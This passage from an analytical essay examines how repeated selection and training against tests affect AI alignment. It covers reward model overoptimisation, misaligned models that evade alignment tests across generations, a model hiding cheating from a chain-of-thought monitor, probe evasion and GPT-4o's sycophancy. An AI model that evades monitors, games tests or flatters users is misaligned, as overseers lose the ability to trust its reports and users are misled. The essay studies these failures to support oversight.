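Suppose a model has ten units of capacity, five for behaviour that the test covers and five for behaviour that it leaves out. Its score equals the first amount, and its true value equals the smaller of the two. Better recipes raise the total to 14, and both amounts grow to seven, so selecting by score also selects for true value. If no further recipe raises the total, models can differ only in how they divide the 14 units, and selecting by score favours a division of ten and four. The score has then doubled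 since the start, while true value has fallen from five to four.

Farm animal breeders have met trade-offs of this kind. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw et al., 1998) reviewed more than 100 studies of chickens, pigs and dairy cattle. Chickens bred for fast growth had more leg disorders and heart failure, and cows bred for high milk yield had more udder infections and lower fertility. The review attributes many of these problems to limited resources. An animal that puts more of its energy into growth or milk has less left for coping with disease and stress. Some of these trade-offs may have existed before selection began, so the side effects are only indirect evidence that a relation between traits was once helpful and later stopped being so.

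Unlike breeders, AI developers can raise the total by pretraining a larger or better base model, which would postpone the trade-off each time. Many good qualities may not compete for capacity at all. Honesty about a medical dose, for example, need not make a model worse at arithmetic. But some qualities probably do compete. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra describes such a trade-off, in which more persistence at hard tasks came with less respect for boundaries.

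The review proposed selecting farm animals on more than production. In the model with 14 units, a division of ten and four would score poorly on a second test that covered the neglected behaviour. The second test would not help with behaviour that neither test covered.

### Overoptimised reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the best-known measurements of a proxy failing under optimization. In 2022, OpenAI researchers ran the paper's experiments on models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score, the gold reward, as the true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

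They then optimised a language model against each proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates to the model's weights make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the model's answers by the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written d, and fitted two curves:

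best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the proxy's failure offsets it. In both curves, gold reward rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their failure offset the gain less. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

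The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If a proxy's curve peaked at 4 nats, it would take about 150 answers to reach the peak and about 24 million to bring gold reward back to where it began. Picking the best of a realistic number of answers can therefore waste effort and lose some of the gain, but is unlikely to do worse than no selection. With reinforcement learning, gold reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

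The researchers guessed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of divergence, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to reach the same proxy score, because each update starts from the model the previous update produced. This makes divergence a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

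Independent normal noise cannot explain a falling gold reward, because it would only have slowed the rise. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the extremal effect, as optimisation pushed answers beyond the kind the proxies were trained on. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in their own reward models, so they suggest that the errors were not independent of true value. The answers that a proxy overrated most may have had features that lowered their gold reward.

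### What later work changed

Later studies found the same rise and fall with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The 2022 paper's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but its formula for best-of-n, which is quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than either formula.

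Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply something missing from the 2022 curves, a rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They model answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the proxy has learned from M comparisons and the optimised model may diverge by at most K nats, the gain in true value can be no more than about

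σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

Here p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on K matches the early part of the older curves. The limit on M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the proxy has no data on the rest. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data has no more information to guide further optimisation.

They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger ones. By the formula alone, doubling the peak gain requires raising pM to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 effective comparisons to a trillion.

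This result limits how much a proxy can help, but it doesn't explain why a proxy would do harm. Once a selector has used all the information in the comparisons, gold reward should level off. It falls only if the proxy's remaining errors favour bad answers, which can happen when the relation between proxy score and gold reward curves downward or when bad answers have more variable scores.

Gui and colleagues found that such falls are uncommon in current reward models. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of several hundred mathematics problems and used four reward models to choose among them. No reward model showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy when it saw both question and answer, but one did when it saw only the answers. On the harder set of problems, its accuracy peaked with four candidates and was six percentage points lower with 256. They also examined 65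 combinations of task and reward model in public data, with 32 answers per question. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

Best-of-n sampling is also safer than reinforcement learning when scores have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that some models can then reach a very high average score while barely diverging from the original, because they very rarely produce an answer that is vastly overrated. A best-of-n sampler has to find such answers by chance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of tails, the expected score from best-of-n sampling can grow only as a power of log n.

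Replacing the proxy can interrupt the decline. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model on new feedback between rounds of optimisation, and overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. But with some ways of starting each new round, the model did not recover from early overoptimisation. The parabola, by contrast, uses the same relation between score and true value throughout.

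The evidence on reward models comes from choosing among answers, rather than among models as a developer does. A language model can write thousands of answers to one prompt, but few developers can afford thousands of finished models. The best-of-n results therefore suggest that choosing once among ten models is a mild form of selection. They cover only one round of selection from a fixed source, so they cannot show what happens after ten rounds in which each starts from the model chosen in the previous one.

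### What one batch can reveal

To tell which regime applies, a developer would need to know how often large errors occur, whether they tend to raise the scores of bad models, and whether the relation between score and true value bends anywhere in the range that later generations might reach. Answering these questions requires knowing the true value of models with unusually high scores, and one batch contains very few of them.

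Gui and colleagues consider two tests that relate to true value in the same way except among the top fraction δ of scores. They show that the expected true value of the model chosen by best-of-N selection differs between the tests by at most Nδ times the full range of true value. If the tests differ only in the top thousandth of scores, a choice among ten models can reveal a difference of at most 1 per cent of that range. To be 95 per cent confident that a grading fault affects fewer than one in 1,000 candidates, a developer would have to examine about 3,000 without finding it.

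Some methods try to work without measuring true value. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the score's upper tail and adjusts how hard to select. But the scores alone are not enough to tell whether a heavy tail comes from a few excellent candidates or a few enormous errors. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. That is reasonable for mathematics problems that a model often solves, but it is wrong when wrong answers score higher on average. Gui and colleagues do measure true value, using half of the data to choose how many candidates to compare and the other half to check the choice. Their method worked where answers were easy to check, and alignment is harder to check.

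A gentle bend is just as hard to see. In the parabola example, the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.99 in the first batch, even though the relation reverses later. Suppose a developer could measure every candidate's true value, and that factors unrelated to the score made this value vary with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 candidates, the standard error of the estimated bend would be about 1/√(2n), or 0.07, while the bend itself is 0.1. The developer would need about 400 candidates for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the relation were a straight line up to a score of 6 and bent only after that, no number of candidates would be enough.

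This uncertainty supports some caution about long runs of selection. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, very capable systems that pursue a fixed and imperfect objective lead to catastrophe, while limiting their capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. Similarly, stopping at the third round gives the best outcome in the parabola example. The right amount is hard to find, and Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They add that the strong regime is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. Tests of real reward models do not support this second claim for the amounts of selection tried so far, but those amounts are small compared with ten inherited rounds.

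A developer could get some warning by measuring true value again in every generation, on low scorers as well as high ones. In the parabola example, the correlation falls from 0.94 in the third batch to 0.47 in the fourth and −0.85 in the fifth, so the developer has about one round to notice. The measurement helps only if the results arrive before the next round begins. If a fault takes six months of use to appear and the developer releases a model every three months, the developer will have built two more generations by then.

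## Whether discarding failed models differs from training against the test

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that training against a test for misalignment is doomed, but that discarding models that fail it is a good idea. His argument assumes that the developer starts from scratch after every failure. Building each generation from the last survivor is somewhere between discarding failed models and training against the test, so the argument needs extending before it applies to a line of models.

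### One test, two results

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, only one in ten of which works. An alignment test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. It is also easy to evade, because a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails would make it pass and leave it misaligned.

Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, and discards it if it fails the test, repeating this until a model passes. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned. The test would pass 90 of each, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Getting a model that passes takes between five and six attempts on average.

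The developer could instead penalise failure during training. Training would then push each failing model towards the nearest one that passes, which for a misaligned model is also misaligned. If all 1,000 models end up passing, only 100 of them are aligned, so a model that passes still has only the original 10 per cent chance of being aligned. MacDermott calls this result probable rather than certain because the set-up does not determine what path training takes. The 50 per cent from resampling follows from Bayes's rule. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later essay on which measures of good behaviour developers should train on, explains that the rule applies cleanly because resampling does not push models towards cases the test gets wrong.

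MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first who can do it really speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize. Passers-by who speak no French get a chatbot to translate it before they reach him.

### How far real validation is from random search

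MacDermott acknowledges that developers learn from earlier scores and usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. He still thinks ordinary validation is far from gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training) and plausibly much closer to random search. Developers can overfit to validation data, but he notes that in practice this is much less of a problem than overfitting to training data.

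That view is reasonable for a single project in which people try a few dozen variations, but it fits Chen and colleagues' automated searches less well because the agents built on one another's recipes. The more each attempt borrows from the last successful one, the less the 50 per cent figure applies.

MacDermott also accepts that the test may be too weak. If only 1 per cent of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2 per cent. He suggests that several decent, independent tests could together be as good as one very good test. A model would have to pass seven tests as weak as this one to bring the chance above 50 per cent.

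### Ideas that fail together

The 50 per cent figure also holds only if the ideas succeed or fail independently. One published objection to this assumption is that alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas will work, or so hard that almost none will. MacDermott agreed, but replied that testing still helps whenever some ideas work and others don't.

Shared causes of failure matter more than that exchange suggests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that alignment is easy, in which case 90 per cent of ideas work, and a 90 per cent chance that it is hard, in which case only one idea in 90 works. A random idea still has a 10 per cent chance of working, and if the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50 per cent. That chance falls to 22 per cent if one model fails before the pass and to 12 per cent if two do, because each failure is evidence that alignment is hard.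 A developer who keeps going until a model passes gets an aligned one only 18 per cent of the time. How strongly a pass indicates alignment therefore depends on how many models failed before it.

A longer published reply adds that nobody can retrain without limit. Its author guesses that a company might discard several training runs, at $10 billion each, before abandoning the approach. In MacDermott's original example, three attempts produce at least one pass only 45 per cent of the time. If the developer releases a failed model when none passes, the released model is aligned 23 per cent of the time overall. That is still better than 10 per cent, but the advantage is much smaller than in the original example, and it disappears if the developer can make only one attempt.

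### When training on the test helps

The longer reply also disputes the claim that developers are always better off keeping a test out of training. It puts the point in terms of odds, the ratio of aligned to misaligned models:

odds(aligned | passes) = [P(passes | aligned) / P(passes | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

The ratio in brackets measures how informative the test is. In MacDermott's example it is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds before testing are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass, which are the product of the two, are even. Both the ratio and the odds before testing depend on how the developer trained the models. Training on the test may lower the ratio, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned before testing.

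Suppose training on the test raises the base rate from 10 to 40 per cent and cuts the ratio from 9 to 3. The odds after a pass are then 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from discarding alone. If the ratio falls to 1, a pass gives no information and the probability stays at 40 per cent, which is worse than discarding alone. In that case, training would have to raise the base rate above 50 per cent to do better.

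The base rate could rise if a model's values form early and then persist. A weak model may be unable to fake its answers, so rewarding good answers at that stage might improve its values. By the end of training the model may be clever enough to pass the test whatever its values are, but by then training against the test would already have shaped them. The reply includes no measurements to support this account of how training might go.

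Training on a badly chosen test can also be worse than having no test. If a developer rewards models for confessing few mistakes, a mostly aligned model with small faults will lose points for reporting them, while a misaligned model can hide its own. The ratio of the aligned model's chance of passing to the misaligned model's then drops below 1, so a pass is evidence against alignment.

Training against a test that is easy to evade doesn't necessarily teach models to evade it. That depends on what else the training rewards. If a misaligned model that fails the test earns ten units more from the other rewards than one that evades it, a one-unit penalty for failing changes little.

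Experiments have had mixed results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes OpenAI work in which a monitor read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and penalised signs of cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in the reasoning. The essay also describes experiments with a lie detector by the research group FAR. Models learned to evade a weak detector, but a sufficiently accurate one made them more honest. MacDermott's 10 per cent is therefore a real danger with weak tests and less likely with strong ones.

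The longer reply holds that the best use of a good test and spare training runs is to identify bad training ideas and stop using them. This beats random resampling because the developer learns from each failure. That learning also makes the search adaptive, and the more the developer learns from the test, the less the results resemble random draws from a fixed list.

### Tests that share their blind spots

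A test is far more informative about a finished model if the developer has kept it out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore argues that developers should train on some tests and save others for evaluation. It adds that even a test kept out of training loses some of its value if it misses the same faults as the tests used in training.

The researcher Neel Nanda gives the example of probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. If a developer trained a model against one fixed probe, a new probe built afterward to check the result would probably still work. If the developer instead rebuilt the probe every 100 steps during training, the model would probably learn to represent its thoughts in ways that no such probe could read. A new probe built afterward would then miss the same things as the earlier ones, even though the model had never trained against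 it.

One published suggestion is to train against almost none of the tests, use some to choose between methods, and reserve the best for warning of problems. A critic of such schemes argues that when a warning disappears, the developer usually can't tell whether the fault is gone or the test has stopped detecting it. A reserved test helps with this only while its errors differ from those of the tests that guided development.

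### Passing the same test in every generation

MacDermott's developer tests each model once. Someone who selects over several generations tests the successors of models that have already passed a test, and how much evidence a second pass adds depends on why the errors occur. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose we start with the same 1,000 models, 100 aligned and 900 misaligned, and each survivor has one successor, which is aligned if its parent was and misaligned otherwise. After the first test, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models remain.

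If the errors are random and independent on each test, 81 aligned models and nine misaligned ones pass the second test, and the aligned share rises to 90 per cent. If successors inherit both kinds of error, every survivor, aligned or misaligned, passes again for the same reason as before, and the aligned share stays at 50 per cent however often the developer repeats the test. The share falls if misaligned survivors always evade the test while aligned models still fail at random 10 per cent of the time.

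| Tests passed | Aligned share, all errors fresh luck | Aligned share, both kinds of error inherited | Aligned share, evaders always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 47% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 28% |

With perfect evaders, the aligned share drops below 10 per cent after 22 tests. Discarding models then produces the result that MacDermott expected from training against the test, although the developer never changed a model to make it pass. This happens because the test keeps removing aligned models by accident and never removes the evaders. If aligned models failed only 1 per cent of the time, their share would still be 50 per cent after ten tests, so fewer false alarms would prevent most of the decline.

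Real errors are probably a mixture of luck and lasting evasion. Suppose misaligned models pass by luck, but in each new generation 5 per cent of those still relying on luck become permanent evaders. The aligned share rises to 93 per cent by the fourth test, then slips to 88 per cent by the tenth and falls below half only after 29 tests. Under these assumptions, a few rounds of testing do a great deal of good, and serious harm takes decades to arrive if a generation lasts a year. This calculation can't establish whether evasion arises in models and passes to their successors this way.

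The developer sees only how many models pass. On the second test, half pass if the errors are due to luck, 95 per cent if there are perfect evaders, and all of them if both kinds of error are inherited. If the errors are due to luck, the pass rate later rises towards 90 per cent but no higher, because even aligned models fail one time in ten. A higher pass rate would therefore be a warning, although most developers would be pleased by it. To recognise the warning, they would need to know how often aligned models fail, which requires some models whose alignment they have established in another way.

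Changing the test also helps. If successors inherit both kinds of error and the developer replaces the second test with an equally accurate one whose errors are unrelated, the aligned share rises to 90 per cent. These figures don't account for overfitting to a test with a limited set of questions.

### Releasing whatever wins with users

Companies also select by how users react. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its product to a small random share of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. If the company releases only the updates that do better, and builds each update on the last release, it is selecting cumulatively for whatever the A/B test measures.

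Some critics argue that this makes A/B testing a slow form of optimisation. They point out that if updates were random, it would be an evolutionary algorithm in which only the changes that please users survive. They also compare it with a simple kind of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers with 1 and bad answers with 0. The algorithm changes the weights only after a good answer, just as the company keeps only the updates that win.

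Comparing A/B testing to reinforcement learning correctly describes the direction of the pressure on models but overstates its strength. Reinforcement learning derives each change from the successful answer, so the change makes similar answers more likely. An A/B test only accepts or rejects a change produced some other way. It also supplies at most one bit of information per update, whereas a training run draws on a huge number of graded answers. One statement of the argument, which counted five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025, concedes that the total pressure is low and had probably not shaped models much by then.

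A rough calculation shows when the pressure would begin to matter. Suppose each proposed update changes user retention (how many people keep coming back) and flattery by random amounts that average zero and have a correlation of 0.5. If the company releases only the updates that increase retention, each release raises flattery by an average of 0.4 standard deviations of one update's effect. After five releases the expected rise is 2.0, about as large as the random variation in the total, so flattery could easily have fallen. After 50 releases, which would take ten months at five a month, the expected rise is 20, three times the random variation.

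This probably overstates the effect, because real A/B tests are noisy, companies release some updates for other reasons, and a new base model may remove part of the accumulated effect. The choice of measure also matters. Retention is easier to measure than helpfulness, but an assistant can keep users either by being more helpful or by agreeing with them, hiding its uncertainty and encouraging emotional attachment.

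### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in an A/B test, but the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and the fault was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

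The flattery came from training, in which OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as one for correct answers and one for safe ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

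OpenAI had also done some selection before the release decision. It typically tests many small changes to its training process separately and combines them into one model. The candidate changes in this update involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Those individual results were little help in predicting the combined effect.

OpenAI then chose between two candidates, the updated model and the one already in use. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that this was the wrong call. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the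 company's biggest mistake in the affair was following automated tests and A/B results over its experts' concerns.

The decision failed to remove the sycophancy that training had produced, but did not add to it. If OpenAI had not gone back to the earlier version, the next update could have started from a model with that fault.

The A/B test was a poor check partly because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. OpenAI says its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn users' approval will probably do well in such a test, whether or not it serves them better. The expert testers' impressions were the evidence least tied to user ratings, and they conflicted with the A/B results. The episode therefore supports MacDermott's warning about training on a test more strongly than it supports the claim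 that release decisions alone act like training.

Press reports give retention a larger role. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says the Times also reported that daily and weekly return rates had become the decisive measures of success, and that an internal team had warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the warning came from outside that testing, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

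It is also unclear whether the fault built up over several updates. OpenAI's account focuses on the April release, the latest of five major updates since May 2024. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers.

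If so, user approval influenced both the training and the release of several updates, and the published evidence isn't enough to separate the two effects. Separating them would require a series of updates in which developers used user reactions to decide what to release but never to train the models, and nobody has published one.

Users later influenced selection more directly. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The Decoder attributes both the model's popularity and its danger to the way it built emotional connections with users by mirroring and encouraging them.

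Results from newer models suggest that developers can reverse this kind of drift once they measure it. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, and cites independent studies that found improvements in later models. After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to refine its training to make models less sycophantic. If it uses the same measure for testing and training, future models will pass the test more easily, and passing will be weaker evidence of how they treat users.

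## What happens when the same test is used for many generations

In most of the examples of repeated selection, the developer tests each new batch on fresh requests, so luck in a score disappears after each round. But good test questions are expensive to write, and developers use many tests unchanged for years. When the questions stay the same, models can inherit luck. If a model happens to get a question right, a successor built from its weights will probably get it right too.

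### Candidates fixed in advance and candidates designed from scores

Suppose a test has m items drawn at random from a much larger pool, and each answer is right or wrong. A model's true accuracy is the share of the whole pool it would get right, and its score differs from that by chance. If the developer fixes k candidates before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²m), as Blum and Hardt (2015) set out in *The Ladder*. On average, the top scorer's score then overstates its true accuracy by at most √(ln k / (2m)). With 1,000 items and 100 candidates, that limit is about five percentage points.

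This limit no longer holds when the developer designs each candidate after seeing earlier scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the systematic study of this problem. Standard statistical theory assumes that analysts choose hypotheses before gathering data, but in practice they choose new ones after looking at results from the same data. When they do, the worst-case error is on the order of √(k/m). For 1,000 items and 100 candidates, that is about 0.3, ignoring constants, which is six times the earlier figure.

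Blum and Hardt use a simple attack on a test of yes-or-no questions to show where the extra error comes from. The attacker submits k sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and answers each question by a majority vote of the sets it kept. Each set it kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The attacker has learned about this test but nothing about the subject, so it would score 50 per cent on new questions. The table gives approximate expected scores for a test of 1,000 questions.

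| Sets of random answers | Best single set | Majority vote | Either on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% | 50% |

With 100 sets, the vote gains seven points. √(k/m) alone would give 30, but it leaves out a constant factor, which is about 0.2 for this attack. The two kinds of search differ greatly only with many more candidates.

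Cumulative selection can accumulate lucky guesses even without voting. No developer builds models this way, but imagine a model that guesses every answer on a test of 1,000 true-or-false questions. Each of its ten successors keeps 900 of those answers and guesses the other 100 again. If the developer keeps the top scorer and repeats this for ten rounds, the final score will be about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the best of 100 independent guessers, even though both methods test 100 candidates.

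The overstatement in such a line also has a limit. Choosing one model in ten, ten times over, can produce at most 10¹⁰ different final winners. If the developer uses the scores only to pick winners, we can treat these as candidates fixed in advance. The overstatement is then at most √(ln 10¹⁰ / 2,000), or about 11 points. In general, R rounds on the same test multiply the limit for a single round by √R. The limit rises if the developer also reads the failed answers and designs the next batch around them, because the developer then learns much more about the test than from the winner's name alone.

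### New images for old classifiers

The best-known check on these worst cases comes from image recognition. For almost ten years, researchers compared classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, and often tuned their models on the same images they used to report results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and again paid online workers to pick out those that matched each label. The new sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

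Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop. That left two possible explanations: the models had overfit to the old images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues checked for overfitting by comparing earlier models with later ones. Later models came after more years of tuning on the same test images, so overfitting should have made their gains smaller on new images. But the ranking of models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. For example, an older VGG network scored 93.0 per cent on the original CIFAR-10 test and the best model scored 98.4. On the new images they scored 84.9 and 95.5, so the best model's lead grew from 5.4 points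 to 10.6.

Part of that growth comes from the percentage scale, because a model at 98.4 per cent has little room left to improve on the old test. If we convert the scores to positions on a bell curve, the best model's lead is about 0.67 standard deviations on the old images and 0.66 on the new ones. The lead therefore did not meaningfully grow, but there is no sign that it shrank.

The difficulty of the new images explains the drop better than overfitting does. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how readily workers had matched each image to its label. All three used correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below accuracy on the original test to 2.1 points above it. The experiment can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount. Still, ten years of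 selection on the same images clearly produced classifiers that were better at recognising new ones.

### Kaggle competitions

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by using data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle usually divides each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. A model that has overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private part.

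The study covered 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of this. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, but three of them had very small test sets, one had data from only seven people, and one had not split its data at random.

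In one speech recognition contest, the results were far from the worst case. The contest received 24,263 submissions but had only 3,171 public test items, so the worst-case bound √(k/m) is well above 1 and gives no guarantee. Yet among the top tenth of submissions, the trend differed from perfect agreement between public and private scores by only about one point, with the private scores higher. In another contest, the top submissions scored about a point lower on the private part.

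Roelofs and colleagues found traces of overfitting. Gaps larger than chance would produce were more common among the top submissions than among each team's first attempts. But with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable, and these were too small to change which submissions were good.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small and medium-sized models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, the two had the same test score in 48 per cent of runs, nearly always because they were the same setting. On a smaller language benchmark, the scores matched in only 13 per cent of runs. The average gain from choosing on the test set was usually smaller than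 the ordinary variation between runs.

A model tuned on the test set gained an unfair lead over one that was not, but rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage. The settings were random and did not depend on earlier scores, so this was one-shot selection repeated many times. The experiment is good evidence that choosing among 30 candidates does little harm, but it doesn't measure what happens when each choice builds on the last. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also studied searches for good settings, and found that overfitting to validation data did no harm in about 60 per cent of them.

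### Why the worst case did not happen

One reason is that the models resemble one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. This happened for 85 per cent of images on average, compared with the 62 per cent expected if the models had made mistakes independently. Because the models share mistakes, luck has less influence on the choice between two of them, as is also true of near-copies from one developer.

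ImageNet's large test set also helped. By the standard calculation, 50,000 images are enough to test about 257,000 models fixed in advance, at typical accuracies, with at most a 5 per cent chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point. Mania and colleagues' method raises that number about fourfold by accounting for the similarity between models.

Researchers may also respond to only a small part of the information in test scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that if people notice only when a model clearly beats the previous best, most results don't affect what they try next. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that do machine learning research. If a short text is enough to describe how to build a model, then the model is one of the few that texts of that length can describe, and the text has little room for details specific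 to one test.

Retraining probably offers further protection. Image researchers mostly passed on designs and settings rather than trained weights and trained each network from scratch, so a lucky answer to a particular photograph is unlikely to carry over to the next network. Recht and colleagues say their results give little reason to prefer one explanation over another, and several may be true at once.

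### How far this reassures about alignment tests

Alignment tests often lack some of these protections. Many have a few hundred items, whereas Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum for guarding against overfitting by reuse. With 300 items, ten rounds of best-of-10 selection could overstate accuracy by up to 20 points, compared with 11 for a test of 1,000. Developers also build successive releases on the same weights, which can preserve lucky answers. But successors that share most of their answers also differ less in luck, so each round of selection inflates the score less. Nobody has published a re-test of a whole line of commercial models on fresh alignment questions that would show which effect is stronger.

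Many alignment tests also report separate scores for several criteria, such as honesty, refusals and sycophancy. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that this can make a test much harder to reuse. With a single ranking, developers get new information only when a model sets a new overall record. If users can weight the criteria as they like, many more models can rank first under some weighting. In the worst case, the number of test items needed for accurate results grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k. For a fixed number of criteria, it grows only with ln k.

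They tested the danger on data from four language model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. Their attack built thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to send every question to one of two existing models. The attacker then combined the routers that looked good into a final router that decided by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every task. In the other, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record.

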